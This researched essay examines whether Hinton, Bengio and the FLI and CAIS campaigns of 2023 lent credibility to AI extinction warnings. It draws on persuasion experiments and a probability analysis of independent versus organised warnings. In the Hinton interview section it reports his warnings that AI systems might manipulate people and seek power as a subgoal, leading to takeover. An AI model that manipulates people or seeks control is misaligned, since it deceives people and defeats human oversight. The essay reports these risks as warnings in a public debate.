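# Independent scientists and organized campaigns as sources of credibility for AI risk warnings

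## The warnings of spring 2023 and who issued them

In the spring of 2023, scientists, company heads and campaigners warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Some of the scientists spoke for themselves in interviews and essays. The best known were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) underlies today's AI. Advocacy organizations drafted short texts and collected signatures for them. Hinton and Bengio signed too, and people have argued ever since over how much of the alarm came from the scientists themselves and how much came from organized campaigning.

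### March to May 2023

In mid-March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, then published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which soon became known as the pause letter. In it, FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, and newspapers reported on it on 29 March. Bengio signed it that same day, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded.

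The FLI letter described an "out-of-control race" among labs to build systems that no one, not even their makers, could understand or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilization. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key company, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The letter did not ask for a halt to AI development in general, and the word "extinction" does not appear in its body.

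More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) open letter calling for a pause, according to Aguirre (2024), writing for FLI a year later in *The Pause Letter*. The early lists of signatories call for some caution. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff admitted that the text had leaked onto social media early and that someone had maliciously added people who never signed. Staff wrote that they had since tightened their checks, and they vouched for the names at the top of the list.

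Hinton signed neither that letter nor a separate one about AI risks that 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, released several days later. On 1 May, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Hinton, then 75, had left Google after more than a decade so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In March, while Hinton still worked at Google, CBS News had asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he replied that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

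In May Hinton went further, though not quite as far as FLI. He told Metz that companies should not scale the technology up until they understood whether they could control it, which is close to what the pause letter asked for. Two days after the Times story, he called the threat existential at an MIT Technology Review conference. But he also said there that it was naive to expect anyone to stop while companies and countries compete, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

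On 30 May a second nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no remedy and assigns no responsibility. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed by that day. They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from the major AI companies had not supported the pause letter, and their signatures on this statement gave critics a new objection.

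### The two scientists

Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because, he said, he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which funded most American AI research. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto built a network that learned to identify common objects in photographs. Google paid $44 million for the company the three had started, and Hinton joined Google. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later became chief scientist of OpenAI. Metz recounts this history and could therefore present Hinton as warning against his own life's work. Hinton said that a part of him now regretted that work.

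Bengio spent those years at the University of Montreal and at Mila. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. The ACM (2019), the professional society that gives the prize, credited the three with breakthroughs that made neural networks "a critical component of computing". Bengio's alarm was recent. He explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* why he had signed the pause letter, and added that he probably would not have done so a year before.

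LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign the extinction statement, though the other two winners of the 2018 Turing Award did. Their split matters for any claim that the public should defer, or did defer, to the field's most decorated scientists.

Hinton and Bengio had both signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as had LeCun, Hassabis, Sutskever and Elon Musk. It called for research on keeping AI systems beneficial, and signing it did not commit anyone to the view that AI might kill everyone. But it shows that scientists and campaigners had some contact before 2023.

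### The two organizations

FLI was almost nine years old when it published the pause letter. Its founders, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, were Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tallinn helped create Skype, and Tegmark and Aguirre are physicists. Most of FLI's money up to 2022 came from individuals, but it also received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism. Effective altruism is a philosophical and philanthropic movement whose donors fund much of the research and advocacy on AI risk, and critics of the warnings would often bring it up.

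People who followed AI policy knew the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for its conferences, its research grants and its campaign against autonomous weapons. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar, in California, produced an early set of principles for governing AI. *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, came out the same year and has drawn more than 100 million views, by FLI's count. For the pause letter, FLI gathered scientists' signatures, a method it had been refining for years. According to FLI's *Our history*, it mobilized 3,700 scientists, including 30 Nobel laureates, in support of the United Nations treaty to ban nuclear weapons in 2017, and in 2020 it collected more than 120 signatures, some from top AI researchers, for a letter urging the European Commission to resist industry lobbying over AI rules.

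The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had little public history when it issued the extinction statement in May 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who had a doctorate in machine learning from Berkeley, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. *About Us*, an early CAIS page, lists fourteen employees and collaborators, a conference workshop, an online course, some competitions and a fellowship for philosophers. It also mentions advocacy, by which staff meant persuading other researchers to take safety seriously. A member of the public who read the statement had very probably never heard of CAIS, so any credibility it had with that reader came from its content or its signatories.

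### Who was listening

There is evidence of how journalists, the general public, officials and other AI researchers reacted to the warnings. The kind of evidence differs between groups, and none of it directly shows whom people believed.

Journalists left the fullest record of who was credited with the warnings. On 2 May the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) listed Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger among those who had sounded alarms, but said the AI researchers' concerns were "attracting particular attention". Four weeks later, headlines credited the extinction statement to industry figures instead. Roose's editors at the New York Times used "industry leaders" in their headline, although Hinton and Bengio stand first on CAIS's list of signers. The German broadcaster DW called the signers executives in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk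 of extinction'* (2023), and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement might be hype.

In a July 2023 poll by YouGov, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the wording of the extinction statement. When a student association at Harvard used the same wording with 273 undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports both figures and cautions that the populations, dates and settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

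Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the extinction statement and wrote that his government was looking at it carefully. It is hard to know what influenced officials, because they had other sources. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, for example, had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier that month to talk about regulation.

AI researchers were best able to judge the argument without relying on anyone's reputation, and they disagreed. Many of Hinton's students and colleagues told Metz that the threat was hypothetical.

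### Credibility, independence, orchestration and shielding

*Source credibility* is how far an audience believes a speaker because of who the speaker is. Researchers usually divide it into expertise (whether the speaker knows the subject) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker will be honest about it). A speaker can gain one without the other. Leaving Google did not add to Hinton's knowledge of neural networks, so if it made people more ready to believe him, it did so by making them trust him more.

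*Independence* is freedom from ties that could shape what a speaker says. A speaker can be independent of companies but not of advocacy organizations, or the reverse. In April 2023, Yoshua Bengio held a university post, but the Future of Life Institute's staff had consulted him while writing the pause letter, and he appeared with the institute's representatives at a press conference after its release. Geoffrey Hinton had no part in the letter, but he was a vice president at Google. By the end of May, Hinton had left Google and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

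The *orchestration charge* is the claim that companies, funders or campaigners coordinated the warnings for ends other than the stated one. The dispute is about motive. Nobody disputes the coordination, since an open letter needs an organizer, and FLI and CAIS put their names on theirs. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported an early version of the charge from the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who said CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. This version reflects a fear of *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules meant to constrain them so that those rules serve the companies' interests.

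*Shielding* is the protection against charges of orchestration that a group gains when respected outsiders endorse its message. It depends on whether the audience still sees them as outsiders. Someone who comes to regard Bengio as a member of the campaign has no reason to treat his endorsement as a check on it, and may start to doubt him instead.

### Whom did people believe?

Bengio signed both the FLI open letter and the CAIS statement, and Hinton signed the CAIS statement within a month of announcing that he had left Google. Because both scientists joined campaigns as well as speaking on their own, it is harder to tell whether audiences credited them separately from those campaigns, and whether their names protected FLI and CAIS from the charge of orchestrating the warnings.

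YouGov's 70% figure measures agreement with the extinction statement, which had hundreds of signatories, so that agreement cannot be traced to any one of them. Someone who read the statement and agreed may have trusted Hinton, been struck that Altman would say such a thing about his own product, or noticed how long the list of names was. Many people needed no persuading. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans already thought that AI threatened humanity's future.

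A signature on the pause letter did not fully show what the signer thought. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed a sample of the early signers to learn why experts had signed. FLI conceded at the time that not all signers agreed with the letter completely, so readers who took the list as thousands of experts vouching for one belief may have credited some of them with a view they did not hold.

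An experimenter could avoid part of the difficulty by showing comparable groups of people the same warning under different names. The events of 2023 allow only a much rougher comparison, using the four weeks between 1 May and 30 May, when Hinton had spoken publicly but had not yet signed the 30 May statement. Even then, the press linked him to the campaign. Metz wrote that he had joined "a growing chorus of critics" and described the pause letter a few paragraphs later. The next day, DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quoted Hinton as telling the Times that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". In the Times story, those words are quoted from the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed.

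## Why a warning from an independent expert carries weight

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, the Yale psychologists Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested how people respond to the same text under different names. They gave students in a history course short articles on four questions then in dispute, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. For some students, the submarine article ended with the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Others read the same article with the name of Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, at the end. Five days earlier, in a survey that seemed unrelated, about 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and about 1% had said so of Pravda.

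Across the four topics, students moved toward the article's conclusion in a net 23% of cases when they trusted the source and 6.6% when they did not. For the submarine article, the figures were 36% and zero. Yet students did equally well on a quiz about the facts whichever source was named. They had learned what the distrusted articles said but did not accept it, which Hovland and Weiss paraphrased as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

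Four weeks later the gap was gone, as the net change had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to about 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that students had stopped connecting the arguments with the people who made them. They did not expect this to happen when people strongly associate a speaker with a position, as they may well do with Hinton and AI risk. The main analysis also covers only the 61 students who came to class all three times.

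The experiment had no version with a neutral source, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether a respected name had made an article more persuasive or a suspect name had made it less so. If the effect came mostly from suspect names, an advocacy organization gains from a famous scientist's name mainly because it removes a reason for suspicion.

### What speakers know and what they are free to say

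Source credibility has two parts, expertise and honesty, and Oppenheimer and Pravda differed on both. He knew more about atomic engines, and American students expected him to be more honest. Researchers still use much the same two parts. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, had Americans rate a nurse or a chatbot on competence and benevolence in 2025. But this division leaves out bias, which matters for campaigns because an honest and well-informed speaker can still have a slanted view.

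Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied this in a 1978 experiment, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. The researchers varied what participants learned about his past (ties to either industry or environmental interests) and his audience (either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism).

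Listeners suspected the lawyer of two kinds of bias. When his message matched his background, they suspected a *knowledge bias*, meaning that his past had distorted his view of the problem. They still thought he was sincere, but he persuaded them less. When his message matched what his audience wanted to hear, they suspected a *reporting bias*, meaning that he was unwilling to say what he really thought. He again persuaded them less, and they also doubted his sincerity. He was most convincing when his message matched neither his background nor what his audience wanted to hear.

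In this account, listeners ask why the speaker took that position. If a tie or pressure explains it well enough, they have less reason to think the facts do. If the tie favored the opposite position, the facts become the most likely explanation, and listeners find the speaker more credible. This is why people tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's own interest.

Listeners may suspect someone who works for an AI company of reporting bias, meaning that the person isn't saying what they really believe. Resigning can remove that suspicion, as Hinton's departure from Google may have done. But it doesn't remove a knowledge bias, where a person's background has skewed what they believe. Listeners may discount a sincere researcher's warning for this reason if the researcher has spent years among people worried about AI, on grants from donors who share that worry. Vouching for the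 researcher's sincerity doesn't help if listeners never doubted it.

Americans seem to expect reporting bias. According to *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 84% of adults in early 2023 were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their own field. But 70% said that scientists will not publish a finding that runs counter to the interests of the organization running the study. Presumably many people trusted scientists but doubted that their employers would let them speak.

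Wood's own experiment, also in her thesis, gives only partial support. She had 288 women students read interviews with a student called Jim, who first spoke for or against unlimited free speech and later argued about restricting pornography on campus. They rated him less biased and more guided by evidence when his second position did not follow from his first. It is unclear whether he also persuaded more of them, because Wood's results and discussion sections contradict each other and the overall effect was borderline.

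Students who heard the unexpected position also remembered slightly fewer of Jim's arguments. Wood's explanation was that they paid less attention because they already had a good reason to trust him. An earlier study had found the reverse on topics students cared about more. Chaiken (1980) developed the idea that people with little stake in a question rely on cues such as who is speaking, while people with more at stake work through the arguments. If so, a scientist who warns against his own interest may win over casual readers without getting them to examine the case for AI risk.

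*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) provides a closer test, with a scientist as the speaker. It reports two online experiments, each with nearly 500 Americans, about a fictional Dr. Spence who studied the plastics chemical BPA. Participants read that he put public health first, that he put economic growth first, or nothing about his values. In the first experiment, he reported whether BPA was harmful, and participants fell into four groups according to their own priorities and his conclusion. Declaring values that fitted his conclusion lowered his ratings in three of the four groups, compared with only one when the declared values went against it. No group trusted him more for having declared his values. The pattern was weaker in the second experiment, where he recommended a policy.

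In the first experiment, the conclusion itself had a larger effect. Participants who read that BPA was harmful trusted Spence 1.33 points more, on a seven-point scale, than those who read that it was not. So a scientist who raises an alarm may start with an advantage over one who reassures, at least when the alarm is about an industrial product. Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory, and their participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general.

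### How much one more warning adds

Someone who cannot judge an expert's argument can still use probability theory to calculate how much the expert's warning should change their belief. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and the expert would warn with probability 0.6 if it is and 0.2 if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is serious in 100, and the expert warns in 60 of them. It is not serious in the other 900, and the expert warns in 180 of those. The danger is therefore serious in 60 of the 240 situations with a warning, so a listener who hears one should raise their estimate from 10% to 25%.

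The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if serious ÷ chance of a warning if not)

The listener starts at odds of 1 to 9. The expert's ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, which is again a probability of 25%.

How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends only on how many times more likely the expert is to give it if the danger is serious than if it is not. This is why a statement against interest can be strong evidence. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% estimate that the danger is serious. An expert who has much to lose by speaking out might warn with probability 0.3 if the danger is serious and 0.05 if it is not. The ratio is 6, so a single warning raises the estimate to 40%. An expert who profits from alarm might warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.6 if it is not. This expert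 speaks up more often, but the ratio is 1.5, so a warning raises the estimate only to about 14%.

After the first expert's warning has raised the listener's belief to 25%, a second expert also gives a warning. How much this adds depends on how the second warning came about. The table shows the chances of a second warning once the first expert has given one.

| How the second expert comes to warn | Chance if serious | Chance if not | Belief after both |
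|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the question independently | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Joins at an organizer's request, more readily if the danger is serious | 0.8 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Copies the first expert half the time and otherwise judges independently | 0.8 | 0.6 | 31% |
| Joins at an organizer's request, equally readily either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

In the bottom row, the second signature gives the listener no evidence that the danger is serious, because the signer would have signed just as readily if it were not. This is true even if he agrees with every word.

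Signing at an organizer's request does not by itself put an expert in that row. Some experts will have reached their view alone and lacked an occasion to state it. The request affects only when they state it, so they belong in the top row. Anyone who claims the warning was orchestrated therefore needs a reason to think the signers would have signed it whether or not it was true.

Experts who trained in the same small field, read the same papers and talk to each other can share a mistake even if no campaign connects them. Hinton and Bengio come from one such field, so a careful listener would give their two warnings somewhat less weight than two fully independent ones.

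The number of people who sign a warning is weak evidence unless one knows how many were asked and declined. In the example, an expert who has the chance to warn stays silent with probability 0.4 if the danger is serious and 0.8 if it is not, so each refusal halves the odds that the danger is serious. If an organizer asks three independent experts and all three sign, the listener's estimate of the probability of serious danger should rise from 10% to 75%. If the organizer asks ten and only the same three sign, it should fall from 10% to about 2%.

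A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, because people also fail to sign when they dislike the wording or never open the email. An organizer who approaches only known sympathizers will get few refusals, so a long list from such an organizer mostly reflects how many sympathizers they know. A reader could not tell from the pause letter's 30,000 signatures alone whether most AI researchers agreed with it or hardly any did.

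### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

By signing the pause letter, Bengio also asked labs and governments to act. Many scientists believe that making such requests damages their credibility. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear that the public will stop believing scientists who advocate from the fear that colleagues will doubt their ability to do objective work. Experimenters have mostly studied the first.

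John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reported that they recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans online. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate expert, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The posts represented six levels of advocacy. At the low end, Wilson only reported a finding, such as that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million. At higher levels, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for strong action without specifying any, or asked for strict limits on emissions from coal plants. In one version, he called for more nuclear power plants.

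Participants found Wilson about equally credible in every version except the one in which he recommended nuclear power, where he was only slightly less credible, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Their trust in scientists in general hardly changed. The researchers suspected that people had reacted to the policy itself, not to a scientist recommending one. Nuclear plants are relatively unpopular with Americans, as dana1981 (2017) pointed out in *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*.

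The experiment tested only mild advocacy. Participants saw only a post about an interview, and they rated all the posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated, one of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. With only about 200 people reading each post, the experiment could have missed a small loss of credibility.

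Several of the same researchers then tested other topics. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues showed 2,453 Americans an extract from a newspaper opinion piece by Dr. Wilson, now about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He described the danger and either proposed nothing, made a proposal that most people would accept, or made a divisive one. Participants rated his credibility on an eight-point scale.

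The uncontroversial proposals never lowered his rating, and they raised it by 0.28 points for severe weather and 0.29 for climate change, where he suggested tax rebates for solar panels. Among the divisive proposals, a call for compulsory yearly flu shots lowered his rating by 0.38 points, a call to restrict building on the coast raised it by 0.26, and the proposals on marijuana and climate change made no clear difference. Beall and colleagues concluded that the particular topic and proposal mattered more than how controversial the proposal was.

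They also asked participants what they thought motivated Wilson. People who believed he wanted to serve the public rated him higher on all four topics, and people who believed he was promoting himself rated him lower. Those who believed he wanted to persuade people did not rate him lower, and they rated him higher on flu and climate change. These are correlations, since nobody can randomly assign what a participant thinks of a speaker's motives. Still, they suggest that audiences do not mind a scientist who campaigns as long as they think well of his reasons.

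Expressing partisan views can make a scientist less credible. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics with political posts modelled on real tweets. Respondents found strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. Moderate posts lowered credibility by 9% for Republican scientists and 7% for Democratic ones. A second sample of 2,000 produced the same main results. Most of the penalty came from respondents who supported the other party. Democrats, for instance, rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about the same.

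This does not contradict Kotcher's result, because Wilson recommended policies and never revealed a party. But once the parties have taken sides on a subject, a scientist can acquire a political label just by addressing it. In another experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, economists lost credibility with Republicans when they shared research whose message went against Republican views, and lost more if they also gave a left-leaning signal.

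*Science shouldn't be political* (2026) argues that political involvement is justified only in the rare cases where science gains more from it than it loses in public trust. The experiments give reason to doubt that such cases are rare, at least for policy advice. Alabrese and colleagues found that partisan posts substantially reduced scientists' credibility, but in the two George Mason experiments policy advice usually did not reduce it.

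Koetke (2024) reports experiments on medical, psychological and climate research in which people trusted a scientist more, and believed the research more, when the scientist was described as intellectually humble, meaning ready to accept that they may be wrong. Hinton and Bengio both said in 2023 that they had changed their minds. That could have helped them in the same way, though the experiments didn't test a change of mind about a whole field.

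### From climate scientists to AI scientists

Most of this evidence is about climate change and health, and the scientists in it are fictional. Unlike Hinton, Dr. Wilson had no reputation before the experiment and no rival of equal standing to contradict him. LeCun's disagreement with Hinton was in the news in 2023, and Beall and colleagues list the lack of an opposing voice as a limitation of their experiment.

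Wilson also always spoke for himself, and Eos noted that people might have reacted differently if the advocacy had come from an institution. No experiment described here had participants compare a scientist who warns alone with the same scientist warning as part of a campaign, so the claim that people give coordinated warnings less weight remains an inference from the probability example and the work on bias.

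Within those limits, the studies suggest how each statement might have affected its signers' credibility. The extinction statement proposed no policy, and most voters in YouGov's poll agreed with it, so it resembles the uncontroversial proposals that left Wilson's credibility intact or improved it. The pause letter asked for something specific and disputed, so its signers were more likely to lose credibility with people who disliked the idea of a pause.

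The names may also have mattered less than the message. Landrum and colleagues found that when people judged health advice, its fit with their expectations mattered at least as much as whether it came from a nurse or an AI system. They also found that surprising advice lost more credibility when the stakes were high. Readers who found the idea of extinction by software absurd might therefore have resisted the warning whoever it came from.

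Climate science and AI differ most in what counts as a statement against interest. Climate scientists warn about emissions that other people produce, whereas Hinton and Bengio warned about a technology they had helped to invent. Their warning reflects badly on their own work, which should make it more believable. But a sceptic can also hear it as a boast, because it implies that their work was powerful enough to threaten humanity.

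## Hinton's departure from Google and how independent it made him

Hinton gave Google notice in April 2023. In the last week of the month he talked at length with Metz at his house in Toronto, and on Thursday 27 April he had a call with Sundar Pichai, who headed both Google and its parent, Alphabet. Hinton would not tell Metz what the call was about. The New York Times ran the story on Monday 1 May, and by Friday Hinton had repeated his warning on CNN, at an MIT conference and on PBS.

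A story spread that Hinton, an eminent scientist, had quit Google so that he could tell the truth. He disputed one version of it on the first day and most of the rest two years later.

### The interviews of May 2023

Hinton's most immediate worry in the Times interview was that fake photos, videos and text would flood the internet. His next worry was the loss of office jobs, and he saw a threat to humanity as further off. He had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he changed his mind in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more data. According to the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times, he told graduates in Mumbai as late as 2021 that autonomous weapons scared him far more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off".

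In a CNN interview on 2 May 2023, Hinton told Jake Tapper that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". He said that he had no solution and was no expert on regulation, but he hoped that the United States and China could cooperate against an AI takeover because both would lose from one. He said he had not signed the pause letter because the Chinese would not stop if Americans did, and it would be very hard to check.

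Metz had reported a different reason the day before, which was that Hinton did not want to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Both reasons may be true, but they have different implications for his independence, because his remark about China was a disagreement with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), while his reluctance to criticize companies was an employee's caution.

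Hinton spoke to the MIT Technology Review conference on 3 May by video from his home. He said AI systems would learn how to manipulate people from novels and from Machiavelli, and could get people to pull levers that the systems could not reach themselves. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, quotes him as adding, "I'm not sure there is a solution". In a separate interview with the magazine, quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

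He explained his reasoning most fully on PBS on 5 May, in an interview that Bennett and Cuevas published. He said the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the AI systems of the time had about one trillion. Yet those systems could learn far more than any one person knows, which suggested to him that they had a better way of learning than the brain. He said such a system might also seek power, because it works out smaller goals to reach the one people give it, as a traveller going to the airport first finds a taxi. Having more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may try to get it.

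The comparison with the brain came out of Hinton's own research, but people worried about AI risk had been making the point about control for years. His warning was therefore not wholly independent of theirs, even if no organization was involved in it.

But he disagreed with FLI about what to do. He told PBS that it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff", because it could do so much good in medicine and elsewhere. He wanted roughly equal resources spent on making AI more powerful and on keeping it under control. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reports that he told Reuters a pause was "utterly unrealistic". In an NPR report by Allyn (2023) on 28 May, he said that politicians needed to start thinking about the problem now. Two days later he was among the signatories of the extinction statement.

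### What he appeared to have given up

Hinton was a founder of the field, and he seemed to give something up both by expressing regret and by resigning. He told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Metz also reported that Hinton used to answer questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet", but that Hinton no longer did so.

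Some people took Hinton's resignation as an attack on Google. He objected the same day in a tweet, which Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reprinted. He wrote that Metz had implied he left to criticize Google, when he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google "has acted very responsibly". A commentary from the IET, a British engineering body, said that many had first assumed the move was aimed at Google, but that it was unlike the company's disputes with its ethics researchers.

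Hinton was kinder to Google in the tweet than in the article. He had told Metz that Google was a "proper steward" of the technology until 2022, and that it was now racing to deploy the same kind of chatbot as Microsoft. He may have softened his view in the tweet out of courtesy, or the article may have made it sound harsher than he meant.

Hinton's phrase about blowing the whistle made the confusion worse. Korn's written report for CNN used it in the headline, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. A whistleblower usually reveals something an employer wants hidden, and Hinton revealed nothing of the kind about Google.

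Google had not silenced him either. When PBS asked what he could say now that he couldn't before, he replied that he could have spoken freely at Google, but that people who work for a company "tend to self-censor". His record supports this, since he was a Google employee when he gave the Mumbai speech and when he talked to CBS in March 2023 about AI wiping out humanity. Leaving made him more independent, because he no longer had to think about Google's interests, but the change was smaller than if the company had barred him from speaking.

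### "A great story and it's a myth"

In July 2025 Hinton went much further, saying that the media loved the story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth, but "it's a great story and it's a myth." He was speaking on a podcast whose hosts included Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service (full transcript in One Decision, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, 2025).

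Hinton said he had retired because of his age. At 75, he kept forgetting things and was no longer much good at programming. His wish to speak about the risks of AI had affected only the exact date, because he wanted to discuss them at "a particular meeting", which he did not name. It may have been the MIT Technology Review conference, which took place two days after the news broke.

He also said that his boss had invited him to stay, do safety research and say whatever he liked, but he declined because it did not feel right. He said that "you can't take their money and then not be influenced" by the company's interests, and that self-censorship would be inevitable. This matches what he had told PBS in 2023. The accounts differ mainly in how much he had given up. Smithsonian Magazine had noted that the job was only part-time, and O'Brien had written of a 75-year-old "retiring", so an attentive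 reader could already have suspected that the sacrifice was modest.

Hinton's departure is weaker evidence of alarm if he was likely to leave anyway, as some invented figures show. Suppose that before he leaves, a listener thinks there is a 50% chance he is truly alarmed. If he is a researcher with years of work ahead of him, he might quit with probability 0.3 if alarmed and 0.03 if not, so quitting raises the listener's estimate to 91%. If he is 75 and struggling to program, he might leave with probability 0.9 if alarmed and 0.8 if not, so leaving raises it only to 53%.

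Hinton later said he retired because of his age, so his resignation is little evidence of his sincerity. Leaving still made him independent of Google. "I'm now responsible to nobody", he told the hosts. He could easily have kept the more flattering story that he left in protest, so giving it up is some evidence of his honesty.

The correction probably reached far fewer people than the original story, though this is a guess based on the amount of coverage. Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) had introduced Hinton as a man who "quit to speak freely", TIME had given the same reason, and Fortune (2024) repeated it when he won the Nobel Prize.

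### The critics who had left Google earlier

Several women who had clashed with Google years earlier found the admiration for Hinton hard to accept. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had co-led its ethical AI team. In 2020 they and their colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, including that they absorb prejudice from the text they learn from. According to The Guardian's *‘There was all sorts of toxic behaviour’* (2023), managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied that she would resign unless the company explained its objections. She lost her job that December. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned.

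Google fired Mitchell in 2021. Meredith Whittaker, later president of the company behind the messaging app Signal, had left in 2019 after organizing staff against a contract to build image analysis software for military drones. She says Google forced her out, which Google denies.

Mitchell told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. She thought he was privileged to be able to skip over discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography "to worry about something farther off".

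Whittaker was harsher, calling Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She said she had not seen him at any of the staff protests or heard him support anyone when Google began to retaliate. In her view, people who keep quiet while a company punishes critics are "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. She also thought he was enjoying "the glow" of his penitence, though others saw him as damaging his own legacy.

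In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Gebru said that Hinton was nowhere to be seen when she lost her job. In a longer argument in the Guardian, which did not mention him, she said that talk of AI taking over holds the tool responsible instead of the people who build it for profit.

When Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, Hinton said that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving Google, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Whittaker replied to the first point, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong." She found the second stunning, given who suffers from biased systems today. Hinton was more conciliatory on PBS, where he said that he did not want to distract from present harms and that people should work on those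 too.

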